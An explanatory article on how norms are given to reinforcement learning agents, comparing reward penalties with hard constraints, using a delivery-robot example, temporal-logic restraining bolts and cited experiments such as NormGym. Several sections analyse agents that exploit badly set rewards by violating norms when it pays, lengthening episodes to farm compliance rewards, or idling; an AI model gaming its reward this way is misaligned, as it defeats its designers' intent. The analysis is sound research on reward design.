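# Norms as reward penalties versus hard constraints in reinforcement learning agents

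## In what ways can a norm be given to a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers have used this method to master board games and video games and to control robots, vehicles and traffic lights. People doing many of these jobs are expected to follow norms. A norm is an obligation, prohibition or permission about how an agent ought to act. Agents can violate norms, unlike physical laws. Traffic law is the usual example. Neufeld (2023) remarks in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a self-driving car that ignored it "would be next to useless".

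A designer can give a norm to a learning agent mainly as a penalty or as a hard constraint. A penalty is a negative reward for each violation, which the agent weighs against the rewards from its task. With a hard constraint, some component makes the violating actions unavailable to the agent. Intermediate methods cap the expected amount of violation or rank compliance above the task. The choice affects whether the trained agent will still break the norm, how fast it learns, and what anyone can prove about its behaviour beforehand.

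### Reinforcement learning in brief

The standard mathematical model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and a numerical reward for taking each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

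In a simple example, a delivery robot is in a depot with one parcel. It receives a reward of 10 for delivering the parcel and 0 for any other step. A short route takes three actions, the second of which brings the robot into a room it must not enter. A compliant route takes six actions and avoids the room. The robot chooses a route with its first move and cannot turn back. It can also wait, which earns 0.

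The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode (here, one attempt at a delivery), with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. This gives r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. If γ is 0.9 and the first action is undiscounted, delivery on the third action is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.10, and delivery on the sixth is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90. A robot that only ever waits has a return of 0. The norm doesn't affect any of these figures, so a robot that maximises this return goes through the room, which gives it 2.20 more than staying out.

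Learning algorithms mostly work with a finer quantity, the Q-value. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose the robot maximizes its return after its first action. In the depot, setting off on the short route then has a Q-value of 8.10, and setting off on the compliant route has a Q-value of 5.90. Waiting for one step has a Q-value of 0.9 × 8.10 = 7.29, because the robot can still take the short route afterwards. An agent that knows the right Q-values can choose the action with the highest one without further planning.

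The agent seldom knows them at the start, and it often has no model of its environment either. In Q-learning, the method that Neufeld uses by default, the agent corrects its estimates after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward that followed and s′ the next state. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If α = 0.5 and every estimate begins at 0, the first delivery by the short route raises the Q-value of the final action from 0 to 5. On the second trip, the Q-value of the action before it, the step into the room, rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The value of the delivery spreads backwards along the route by one step per trip, and after many trips the Q-values of the three actions settle at 8.10, 9 and 10.

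The agent can only discover routes by sometimes trying actions that look poor. A common method is to pick a random action with some small probability and the best-looking action otherwise. A robot that explores this way will eventually enter the room during training, whatever policy it ends up with, unless the designer has blocked the door.

### Kinds of norm

Most of the vocabulary for norms comes from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and related notions. An obligation requires something, usually under a condition. For example, if someone gives you a present, you ought to thank them. Logicians write O(A | B) for "when B is true, A is obligatory". A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, such as exceeding the speed limit, so F(A | B), "when B is true, A is forbidden", means the same as O(not-A | B).

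An agent can decline to use a permission but cannot violate it. An action is permitted in the weak sense if no norm forbids it. A strong permission is explicit and makes an exception to another norm. For example, an ambulance on an emergency call may pass a red light at which everyone else must stop.

A counts-as norm, also called a constitutive norm, links a plain fact to a category used in other norms. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives the example that taking an item from a shop without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the manager. Without such norms, a violation can go unnoticed. Neufeld imagines a rule against violating patient privacy and a record showing that somebody opened file X. These two don't establish a breach without a counts-as norm stating that opening file X violates patient privacy. Robots routinely need such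 norms because their sensors register positions and objects rather than legal categories.

A violation occurs when something is obligatory and is not the case. If you ought to lock the door at night, you are in violation when it is night and the door is unlocked. A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only when someone has violated another norm. For example, you should return a library book on time, and if you are late you should pay the fine. Neufeld distinguishes two versions. In the compensatory version, meeting the secondary obligation makes up for the original breach, as many people think library fines do. In the sub-ideal version, nothing makes up for it. The standard example is Forrester's paradox, in which you ought not to murder, but if you do, you ought to do it gently. A designer has to know which version a rule belongs to, because under the compensatory version a robot may break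 the primary norm any number of times, provided it meets the secondary obligation each time.

### Norms that extend over time

The reward in a Markov decision process depends on a single step, while many norms concern a whole sequence of steps. Temporal logic can express such norms. The designer labels states with terms such as "room", "delivered" or "deadline" and writes formulas about the order in which the labels appear. Linear temporal logic, the most widely used version, adds the operators G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("in the next state") and U ("until") to ordinary logic.

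In linear temporal logic, "Never enter the room" becomes G ¬room, which means that the label "room" is absent in every state. "Deliver before the deadline" becomes ¬deadline U delivered, which means that the deadline does not arrive until the delivery has happened. These formulas are examples of two common families of norm. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, distinguish maintenance obligations, which hold in every state until some deadline, from achievement obligations, which the agent must fulfil at some point before a deadline. They use a variant of the logic for finite sequences, which suits a robot whose working day ends.

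Checking a formula does not require the full history of the episode, because standard algorithms translate the formula into a finite automaton, a device with a few internal states and a table for moving between them. The automaton for "never enter the room" needs two states, "clean" and "broken". It starts in "clean". After each action, it reads the labels of the robot's new state, and if "room" is among them, it moves to "broken" and stays there. The automaton for the delivery norm needs three states. It starts in "pending", moves to "met" if the label "delivered" appears first or to "missed" if "deadline" appears first, and then stays there.

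This memory matters because of the Markov property. Suppose the robot has a contrary-to-duty obligation to report any entry into the room. Two robots may reach the same customer's door by different routes, only one of which passes through the room. Only the robot that took that route has to report, but a policy that depends on position alone must treat both the same. The solution is to define the learning agent's state as the robot's position together with the current state of the automaton. Rewards and policies can then depend on what happened earlier, and ordinary Q-learning works as before. The learning problem gets larger, though, since 100 positions combined with the two automata above make up to 600 states.

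Temporal logic can describe the conditions under which an agent has complied with a norm or violated it, but it cannot express that a violation is wrong. The formula G ¬room, for example, is true of some episodes and false of others, but nothing in it marks the false ones as wrong. Neufeld proves that no operator of linear temporal logic can directly represent "it is obligatory that". Neufeld and colleagues rely on formulas for violation, and the judgement that a violation is bad has to come from another part of the agent's design.

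### Regimentation and enforcement

The choice between penalties and hard constraints predates its use in reinforcement learning. Researchers on normative multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs interact under common rules, distinguish regimentation from enforcement. Regimentation makes it impossible for agents to break a rule, while enforcement leaves them able to break it but gives them reasons not to. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), who call enforcement "regulation" in *Regulated MAS*, credit the distinction to Jones and Sergot's 1993 work on law and computer systems.

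*Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2007) illustrates the difference between hard constraints and penalties with three chess settings in which the rules are the same but the possible games differ. In a computer chess program, nobody can move a rook like a bishop because the program doesn't offer that move. If players can instead move the pieces freely under an automatic referee that never errs, every illegal move is punished, but a player may still make one on purpose, perhaps to distract the opponent. At a live tournament, the referee may also fail to notice an illegal move.

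Enforcing a norm therefore requires a norm about checking for violations and another about reacting to them. Grossi and his co-authors give an example based on Spanish organ allocation, in which the transplant organisation may not use racial data, inspectors should check at random every two months, and a hospital that used such data must pay a fine. They expect that when detection and reaction are certain, an agent will violate a norm only if it values the benefit more than it minds the sanction. They still see good reasons to leave violations possible. For example, a postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by making the courier wait while each customer opens the parcel, but this would slow down everyone's post.

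*The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, models a system as states joined by transitions, much like a Markov decision process, and marks some of the states as violations. Regimentation deletes the transitions into those states. Enforcement keeps the transitions but deters agents from taking them, for instance through sanctions that make a violation irrational. For a learning agent, regimentation removes an action from those available in a state, and a sanction changes a reward.

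Opinions differ on how far to go with regimentation. Noriega and colleagues hold that a constraint no agent can violate resembles a physical law more than a norm, but this objection is about terminology and need not concern someone who only wants a robot to stay out of a room. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) raise a more practical objection in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. They argue that constraints that cover every situation correctly are feasible only in small, controlled environments, and that elsewhere an agent must sometimes be able to break a norm for good reason, like a driverless taxi that speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency. This counts against a hard constraint wherever its designer cannot list the exceptions in advance, but the objection is much weaker for a building with one forbidden room.

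### Four places for the norm

The multi-agent literature usually assumes that whoever makes the norms cannot change how the agents work internally. The designer of a learning agent can, and so has options beyond penalizing violations or making them impossible. The designer can give the agent a norm in four ways: through the reward, a cap on violations, a ranking that puts the norm above the task, or limits on the available actions.

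The most familiar approach is to put the norm in the reward function, so that each violation subtracts a penalty. The agent treats this penalty like any other reward and still maximises a single return. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, points out that the designer has to decide which actions to penalise in which states and how large each penalty should be, and that much of the earlier work relied on handmade reward functions. A normative restraining bolt is a set of temporal-logic formulas that describe violations, each with its own penalty. It makes deciding what to penalise more systematic.

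A violation cap leaves the task's reward alone and keeps a separate count of violations. Every policy then has two figures, an expected return and an expected amount of violation, and the agent looks for the highest return among the policies whose expected violation stays within a limit. The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process:

maximise E[return] subject to E[violations] ≤ d

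The designer chooses the limit d, which need not be zero. Alcaraz describes a related method that works one action at a time. The agent learns one set of Q-values for the task and another for violations, discards the actions whose expected violations exceed a maximum, and takes the remaining action that is best for the task.

A ranking uses the same two figures but sets no rate of exchange between them. The agent compares policies by compliance first and uses the task return only to choose among equally compliant policies. This is also called lexicographic ordering, because words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letters only if their first letters match. The distinction between caps and rankings can blur. In the thresholded lexicographic Q-learning that Neufeld describes, the designer may set a level at which the higher-ranked objective is good enough. All actions that reach that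 level tie, and the agent chooses among them by how well they serve the task.

Finally, the designer can leave the reward unchanged and restrict the available actions, so that the agent picks the best of those that remain. A shield filters actions using a model of the environment and a formal rule, while a normative supervisor filters them by reasoning over a set of norms in each state. Both have to identify a violating action before the agent takes it, whereas a penalty can be applied afterwards.

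## How large must a penalty be before the agent complies?

A penalty deters a violation only if it costs the agent more than the violation earns. For the delivery robot, the short route through the forbidden room has a return of 8.10 and the compliant route has a return of 5.90, so entering the room gains the robot 2.20. It enters with its second action, when the discount is 0.9. A penalty of p therefore leaves the short route with a return of 8.10 − 0.9p, and the two routes are equally good when

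p = (8.10 − 5.90) / 0.9 ≈ 2.44

An agent that has learned the right Q-values complies once the penalty exceeds the break-even penalty, which is the return gained by violating divided by the discount at the moment of violation. Below that level, the robot goes through the room on every delivery and takes the penalty each time. If the break-even penalty is between 2 and 3, raising the penalty from 1 to 2 doesn't reduce violations, but raising it from 2 to 3 eliminates them.

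The break-even penalty depends slightly on when the designer applies it. It rises to 2.71 if the penalty comes on delivery, one step after the robot enters the room, and falls to 2.20 if it comes on the first move, after which the robot can no longer avoid the room.

Imperfect detection matters more. If a sensor at the door registers only half of the robot's entries, taking the short route lowers the robot's return by 0.45p on average, and the break-even penalty doubles to 4.88. If the sensor registers one entry in ten, the penalty has to exceed 24.4.

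### When the compliant route is risky

So far, every penalty above the break-even works equally well, because a robot on the compliant route never incurs it. That changes if the robot can break the norm by accident. Suppose the compliant route runs past the room's open door, and on its second action the robot slips inside with probability 0.05, then carries on without delay. The compliant route now has an expected return of 5.90 − 0.05 × 0.9p = 5.90 − 0.045p. Waiting in the depot still has a return of 0.

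| Penalty | Short route | Compliant route | Waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.30 | 5.81 | 0 | Short route |
| 3 | 5.40 | 5.77 | 0 | Compliant route |
| 10 | −0.90 | 5.45 | 0 | Compliant route |
| 100 | −81.90 | 1.40 | 0 | Compliant route |
| 150 | −126.90 | −0.85 | 0 | Waiting |

The compliant route becomes better than the short one when the penalty exceeds 2.20 / 0.855, or about 2.57, and worse than waiting when the penalty exceeds 5.90 / 0.045, or about 131. Between these two penalties, the robot delivers the parcel and enters the room only by accident. Above 131, it never leaves the depot because a 5% risk of such a large penalty outweighs the reward for delivering the parcel.

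This window looks comfortably wide, but its position depends on facts about the building and the task:

- If a delivery earns 20 instead of 10, both limits double.
- If the compliant route takes 12 actions instead of six, the window runs from 5.80 to about 70.
- If the robot slips half the time, the window runs from 4.88 to 13.1. Once the probability of slipping exceeds 0.73, no penalty makes the robot take the compliant route. It uses the short route for penalties up to 9 and waits for anything larger.
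- If the short route merely skirts the room, with a 10% chance of entry, the penalty has to be at least 49. The robot gains just as much by taking the short route as before, but the two routes now differ by only five percentage points in their risk of a violation.

Designers often use reinforcement learning because they lack an accurate model of the environment. Without one, they don't know how often the robot will slip or how much the best violating policy would earn. They can test several penalties, but a penalty that works in one building may be too small or too large in the next.

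### Why a finite penalty is enough in theory

Engineers long treated penalties for failure as a rule of thumb. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) worked out conditions under which these penalties are guaranteed to work. Their agent must never enter a given set of failure states. In some other states, failure has not happened yet but is unavoidable, as it is for the delivery robot after its first move on the short route. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever.

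Their theorem assumes that actions have deterministic effects, that rewards are bounded and that the agent starts inside the viability kernel. It also assumes that an agent outside the kernel fails within a fixed number of steps T, whatever it does. Under these conditions, there is a finite penalty threshold p\* above which every policy that maximises the penalised return avoids failure and earns at least as much from the task as any other failure-free policy.

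The proof compares the values of states inside and outside the kernel. An agent outside can collect rewards for at most T more steps before it incurs a penalty, which discounting reduces to no less than γᵀp. The value of being outside therefore falls without limit as p grows. An agent inside can follow a policy that never fails, so the states inside have a minimum value that doesn't depend on p. At some finite penalty, even the best state outside has a lower value than the worst state inside, so an optimal agent doesn't leave the kernel.

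The same argument explains why a larger penalty does no harm in theory. An agent that never fails never incurs the penalty, so the penalty cannot affect its choice among the policies that avoid failure. For the delivery robot without slips, the optimal policy is the same whether the penalty is 3 or 3 million.

In discrete time, the threshold is

p\* = [ R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ

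Here R is the highest reward for one step outside the kernel. R_out is the highest reward for an action that does not lead into the kernel, R_in is the lowest reward for one that does, and V_min is the lowest value of any state inside the kernel for an agent that avoids failure. The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but a smaller one may also work. In this basic version, failure ends the episode. Massiani and colleagues note that the result extends to agents that continue after failing, like the delivery robot, if the threshold is raised to account for the reward they can still collect.

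The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay before failure, because γᵀ is in the denominator. Suppose task rewards lie between 0 and 1, V_min is 0 and γ is 0.9. If failure follows within one step, a penalty of 3.3 is enough. If it can take 10 steps, the penalty must be 23, and for 50 steps about 2,150. With γ at 0.99, the figure for 50 steps drops to 68, because a more patient agent gives more weight to a distant penalty. A lemma in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) has a similar form. In its setting, unsafe states are permanent and carry a penalty at every step, and the penalty needed also grows exponentially with the number of steps to failure.

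More patience can also raise the threshold. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 per unit of time while falling off the ledge. If the fall takes one unit and the crossing takes five, their formula gives a threshold of 59 for a short-sighted robot with a time horizon of 0.2 units. The threshold drops to 4.4 at a horizon of 1, then rises to 5.4 at a horizon of 10, because the robot gives more weight to the reward it loses while crossing.

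The size of the penalty needed also depends on the task's reward. In another of their examples, a simulated satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it earns a reward only for resting at its target position, any penalty above zero is enough. If it instead earns a reward of 1 for being near that position, however fast it is moving, it can collect rewards on its way to an unavoidable failure, and the penalty has to reach 111. A reward that discourages high speed and thrust raises the figure to 136, because it makes some safe states unattractive. A designer might choose either of these more informative rewards in the hope of helping the agent learn, but both require a larger penalty.

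### Penalties under chance

The theorem does not apply directly to the slipping robot, because its actions have random effects. Massiani and colleagues expect the result to carry over if "safe" covers only states where the agent can avoid failure despite the randomness. The depot is such a state, but only because the robot can wait there. Waiting there is the only policy certain to keep the robot out of the room, and it earns 0. Penalties above 131 make the robot adopt this policy, so it obeys the norm but makes no deliveries.

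When outcomes depend partly on chance, a more useful aim is to make violations as unlikely as possible while the agent still finishes its task. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) derive a penalty for this in *ROSARL*. They assume that every policy they consider eventually ends the episode, which rules out waiting forever, and that entering an unsafe state ends it at once. Their penalty is the range of the task's rewards multiplied by D/C. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time that any policy takes to end the episode. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of a safe ending. C is 1 in a deterministic environment and approaches 0 as chance increasingly determines the outcome.

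C plays the same role as the difference in risk between the delivery robot's two routes. When a safer policy lowers the probability of a violation only slightly, the penalty must be large for the agent to choose that policy. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that an agent with a penalty above their threshold minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state, for any task rewards within the given range. Computing D and C requires knowledge of every policy under consideration, so in practice their algorithm estimates a penalty from the highest and lowest values the agent has learned so far.

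Even in a deterministic environment, the agent's own policy may be random. Many algorithms for controlling robots use entropy regularisation, which gives the agent a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably. An agent trained this way gives every action some probability, including the forbidden ones. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty then rules out violations completely, although a large enough one makes them as rare as the designer likes. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, the agent's most probable action is always safe, so a designer can train with the randomness and afterwards have the agent always take its most probable action. A larger bonus for unpredictability requires a larger penalty.

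### Why large penalties hinder learning

The theorems describe optimal policies, but an agent in training has only estimates. With a penalty of 100, the slipping robot should take the compliant route, which is worth 1.40. Suppose all Q-values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the robot slips on its first trip. The Q-value of the second action drops to −50. On the next trip, the Q-value of setting out drops to 0.5 × 0.9 × (−50) = −22.5. Waiting still has a Q-value of 0, so from then on the robot sets out only when it explores at random. It needs several such trips without a slip to learn that the route is better than waiting.

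Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured the trade-off between safety and learning speed in a small grid world where a Q-learning agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. A random action replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every step, and the penalty for lava ranged from 0 to 5. Agents settled on unsafe policies when the penalty was small and took longer to settle on any policy when it was large.

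A neural network that estimates Q-values has to represent a penalty of several hundred alongside task rewards of around 1, so an error that is small relative to the penalty can still be larger than the rewards. Massiani and colleagues warn that large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, and suggest choosing the smallest penalty that is large enough. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety once a network approximates the values. *CSPO* (2026) adds that large penalties can make the updates in deep reinforcement learning noisier and the resulting behaviour too cautious.

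The required size also depends on the penalty's shape. If the penalty grows with the square of the agent's excess over a limit, a tiny excess lowers the reward by almost nothing. *CSPO* notes that such smooth penalties typically match the constraint exactly only as their weight goes to infinity. A fixed penalty for each violation does not have this weakness.

Older experiments with robots show how hard it is to find a good weight by trial and error. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with a reward for forward speed and a penalty for power use. With a penalty weight of 0.003, the robot stood still. At 0.001, it ran to the end of the course at about 1.25 metres per second. None of the weights they tried produced a moderate pace until they capped the reward at a target speed. Even then, the robot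 stood still at 0.003 and usually exceeded the target at the smallest weights. The agent weighs a penalty for power use against the task reward in the same way as a penalty for breaking a norm.

Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, tested penalty weights from 0.00001 to 100 on five simulated robots with a limit on average torque. No single weight suited all five. Weights of 1 or more usually reduced both violations and reward, while smaller weights often increased both. With the larger weights, violations sometimes rose again during training. These results are weak evidence about penalties in general, because part of the learning system selected policies by task reward alone.

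Some algorithms cancel out the size of the penalty. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), often used to train language models, makes several attempts at the same task. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the eighth earns −p for a violation. The violating attempt scores −√7, or about −2.65, whether p is 1 or 1,000. *TAP* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents could check for risks before acting. When the experimenters multiplied the negative rewards by 4 or 8, most episodes in risky conditions still ended in a violation, and the agents rarely checked first.

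### The NormGym experiment

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on norms. It is a grid world in which a newcomer joins a community with an unfamiliar, arbitrary norm, such as leaving by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, queuing in a particular shape, or keeping a prescribed number of people in a zone. The newcomer can always break the norm, but receives a visible sanction when it does. Li and colleagues built the benchmark mainly to test language models, and also trained conventional reinforcement learning agents for comparison.

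These agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate Q-values. Li and colleagues trained a separate DQN for each of 50 norms in a café environment, for a million steps each. They did this with both a plain multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a convolutional network (CNN), which is better suited to maps. The agent had to reach a target, such as the counter or a chair, and then leave. It received 10 for each of these two goals and lost 0.1 for each step. In the main version, it also lost 20 for every norm violation and 5 for every collision. In the comparison version, the researchers removed the violation and collision penalties together.

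They tested each agent in three new episodes in the café and three in layouts it had not seen, so each figure below covers 150 episodes. "Task" is the percentage of goals reached, and "task and norm" is the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached both goals without breaking the norm.

| Network | Penalties | Task, café | Task and norm, café | Task, new layouts | Task and norm, new layouts |
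|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | None | 100.0 | 6.7 | 23.7 | 2.0 |
| MLP | Both | 10.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| CNN | None | 98.3 | 8.7 | 34.3 | 4.0 |
| CNN | Both | 16.0 | 12.7 | 11.3 | 2.0 |

The penalties nearly eliminated task success in the café, but the number of episodes with full success rose from 10 to 12 out of 150 for the MLP and from 13 to 19 for the CNN. These gains are tiny and come from a single training run per norm.

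Waiting probably accounts for much of the lost task success. In the café, the penalised agents waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they did nothing else. This is unsurprising given the rewards. Before discounting, an agent earns 20 for reaching both goals, and a single violation cancels that reward. An agent that waits through a 200-step training episode loses 20, so one that still expects to break the norm more than once does better by waiting.

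The penalised agents completed few tasks, but most of those were free of violations, so the penalties affected the agents that kept moving. The successes came mainly under norms about which places an agent may enter, where the MLP fully succeeded in 33.3% of episodes and the CNN in 44.4%. Neither succeeded in any episode under norms about queues or about the timing or direction of movement.

This waiting differs from the delivery robot's, which is the best policy when the penalty exceeds 131. In NormGym, a planner that knew the norm completed every test episode without a violation, so it was possible to do the task and comply. For most norms, the agents probably waited because they had failed to learn how to do both. They may have been unable to follow a few other norms because those depend on events several steps back, such as whether an agent has visited a certain zone before sitting down,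 and the networks' input contained little of that history.

The experiment cannot show how much of the damage came from the norm penalty and how much from the collision penalty. It also tested only one size of each, so a smaller norm penalty might have done better. Li and colleagues tried a more informative task reward, which gave 6 points for each step towards the goal and −6 for each step away. With both penalties still in place, the agents moved more, and task success in the café rose to 39.0% for the MLP and 54.7% for the CNN. Success at task and norm together barely changed for the MLP, at 8.7%, and fell to 7.3% for the CNN.

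### Keeping the agent active

A penalty can make an agent stop acting before it has learned which actions are safe. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) simulates a learner that can attempt a problem or abstain. It succeeds with probability 0.9 on one type of problem and 0.2 on the other. With a reward of 1 for a success and a penalty of 4.5 for an error, attempting the easier type yields an average reward of 0.45, but attempting both types without distinguishing them yields about −1.5. The learner ended up abstaining from everything, although the best policy would have attempted up to 47% of the problems, depending on how well it could tell the types apart. When the penalty was only 1, the average reward for an attempt was positive and the learner did not collapse into total abstention.

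Language models can react similarly. In *RLNVR* (2025), a model faced several penalties that could together outweigh its usual rewards, and it began repeating its prompt. *RLNVR* addressed this by cutting the penalties by 60–75%. Such a cut restores activity, but it may also make the penalty so small that violations become profitable.

*RLVP* (2026) instead recommends penalising only wrong actions, never a failure to act, and keeping the reward for finishing the task as the main signal. It also rewards compliant actions directly and starts training with demonstrations of compliant behaviour for the agent to imitate. In tests over five training runs, a penalty without these additions did not reliably produce agents that both finished the task and complied. The full method did, with almost no violations. However, it fits prohibitions better than obligations, because it never penalises a failure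 to act, such as missing a delivery deadline.

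## How is a written norm turned into a penalty, and how can the agent get round it?

A missed deadline is harder to penalise than entry into a forbidden room, because it depends on what the robot did earlier. Suppose the delivery robot is in a corridor when a bell marks the deadline. It has complied if it has already delivered the parcel, and violated the norm otherwise. A reward based only on the robot's position, its next action and the bell has to be the same in both cases.

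A designer could add a marker such as "parcel delivered" to the state by hand. That works for one deadline, but norms with several stages need more markers, and the right ones soon become very difficult to find. The automata that track temporal-logic formulas supply these markers automatically.

### Restraining bolts

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) used such automata to control a learning agent. A restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, is a set of temporal-logic formulas, each with a reward. Software translates each formula into an automaton and runs it alongside the agent. After each action, the software updates the automata, gives their new states to the agent as extra inputs, and adds the reward for any formula that the episode so far satisfies.

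The agent therefore learns in an extended decision process. Each of its states combines the agent's own state s with the states q₁, …, qₘ of the automata:

(q₁, …, qₘ, s)

This restores the Markov property. De Giacomo and colleagues build on an earlier theorem that an optimal policy for the extended process is also optimal for the original problem, where rewards depend on history.

The bolt can have its own sensors. In one example, a robot serving drinks and snacks at a party perceives where people and objects are, while the bolt also tracks people's ages and what they have received. The bolt can then require one drink and one snack for each guest and no alcohol for minors, but the robot receives only the automaton's state from the bolt. The proof that this works assumes that the hidden information does not help predict what happens next, and this assumption can fail. If the guests stand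 in the same places every evening, the robot can learn where not to serve alcohol. If they move around and the robot cannot perceive their ages, it cannot learn whom to refuse, because the automaton registers the mistake only after the robot has served the drink.

De Giacomo and colleagues also tested two agents in Breakout, a video game in which the player clears bricks by bouncing a ball off a paddle. One agent could only move the paddle, and the other could also shoot. The bolt required them to clear the columns from left to right. Neither agent perceived which bricks remained, but both could track their progress through the automaton's state. Both learned to clear the columns in order, using different policies.

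### Why rewarding compliance fails

A restraining bolt rewards the agent for satisfying a formula. To use it for a norm, a designer might choose a formula that is true as long as the agent complies, such as G ¬room ("always stay out of the room"). This formula is true from the start, so an agent that stays out of the room earns the reward at every step and can earn more by making the episode longer.

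Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward of c for every step that ends outside the room, and the episode continues until it delivers the parcel. The compliant route has a return of 5.90 + 4.69c. The short route has a return of 8.10 + 1.81c, because it has fewer steps and one of them earns no compliance reward. Waiting forever has a return of 10c. The robot takes the compliant route only if c is between 0.76 and 1.11. If c is smaller, it goes through the room, and if c is larger, it never delivers the parcel.

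Sometimes no compliance reward makes the agent behave as intended. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) demonstrates this with a simulated merchant that gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The merchant earns 50 for each item it gathers and another 100 for each it brings to the market, and a norm forbids it to take wood. It can comply by selling only ore, or break the norm by selling both. It can also stay in an area full of bandits and keep trying to escape, which never succeeds, until the episode ends after 15 attempts with a penalty of 50. With a discount factor of 0.9, the merchant leaves the wood alone only if the compliance reward exceeds 103.1 per step, but it leaves the bandits only if the reward is below 60.0. In the paper's experiments, agents did get stuck in cycles.

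The contradiction depends on how much reward a violation forfeits. The calculation deducts one step's reward. But taken literally, "never take wood" remains false once the merchant has taken some, so a single violation should forfeit all later compliance rewards. Any reward between about 22 and 60 would then produce the compliant policy, while a reward above 60 would still keep the merchant among the bandits. A merchant that had already taken wood would also lose nothing by taking more.

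De Giacomo and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by ending each episode as soon as the agent satisfied a formula. This suits a task with an end point, such as clearing a row of columns, but not a prohibition, which the agent satisfies from the start.

### Penalising violations instead

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the method. Their normative restraining bolt contains violation specifications, which are formulas that become true when the agent violates a norm, and attaches a penalty to each. They took the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose breach necessarily leads to a sanction. The penalty marks the violation as bad, a judgement that temporal logic cannot express.

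For the forbidden room, the designer starts with the compliance formula G ¬room and negates it. The result is F room, "the robot is eventually in the room". Its automaton is the same one as before, with the states "clean" and "broken", and reaching "broken" triggers the penalty. The reward for a step is

R′ = R − (the sum of the penalties for all formulas that have just become true)

A robot on the short route therefore incurs the penalty on its second action, when it enters the room and the automaton moves to "broken". The automaton then has to reset to "clean". Without a reset, it would normally stay in "broken" for the rest of the episode, so the robot would incur the penalty at every later step, even after leaving the room, and a second entry would add no further penalty. Neufeld and colleagues found that their merchant avoided a second dangerous area only because the automaton reset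 after the first. With the reset, each step in the room counts as a separate violation, so a robot that spends four steps there incurs four penalties. A designer who wants to penalise each visit once needs a label for entering the room rather than for being in it.

The deadline norm has a trigger, a requirement and a deadline: after an order arrives, the robot must deliver before the bell rings. Its violation specification is

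F (order ∧ (¬delivered U bell))

which means that at some point an order arrives and the robot does not deliver before the bell. The automaton starts in "idle" and moves to "pending" when the order arrives. A delivery returns it to "idle". If the bell rings first, the automaton moves to "missed", the robot incurs the penalty, and the automaton resets to "idle". A delivery in the same step as the bell is too late.

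This norm can get an inactive robot moving. With a penalty of 150 for the room and a 5% chance of slipping into it, the robot waited, because the compliant route had a return of −0.85 and waiting had a return of 0. Suppose the order arrives at the start, the bell rings on the seventh action, and the penalty for missing that deadline is q. If the robot leaves at once, it can deliver on its sixth action. Waiting now has a return of −0.9⁶q, or −0.53q, so the robot sets out if q exceeds 1.59.

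A maintenance obligation needs a different reset. For example, the robot might have to stay out of the corridor after an alarm until the all-clear. If it violates this norm, the automaton returns to the state it was in just before the violation, so every further step in the corridor counts as another violation. Resetting to the initial state would lose the information that the alarm had sounded.

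| Norm | Violation specification | State after a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Never be in the room | F room | Initial state |
| After an order, deliver before the bell | F (order ∧ (¬delivered U bell)) | Initial state |
| After an alarm, stay out of the corridor until the all-clear | F (alarm ∧ (¬clear U corridor)) | Previous state |

Neufeld and colleagues tested a deadline in the merchant's world. The merchant had to reach the market before sunset or incur a penalty of 50. After 5,000 training episodes, it took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived before sunset.

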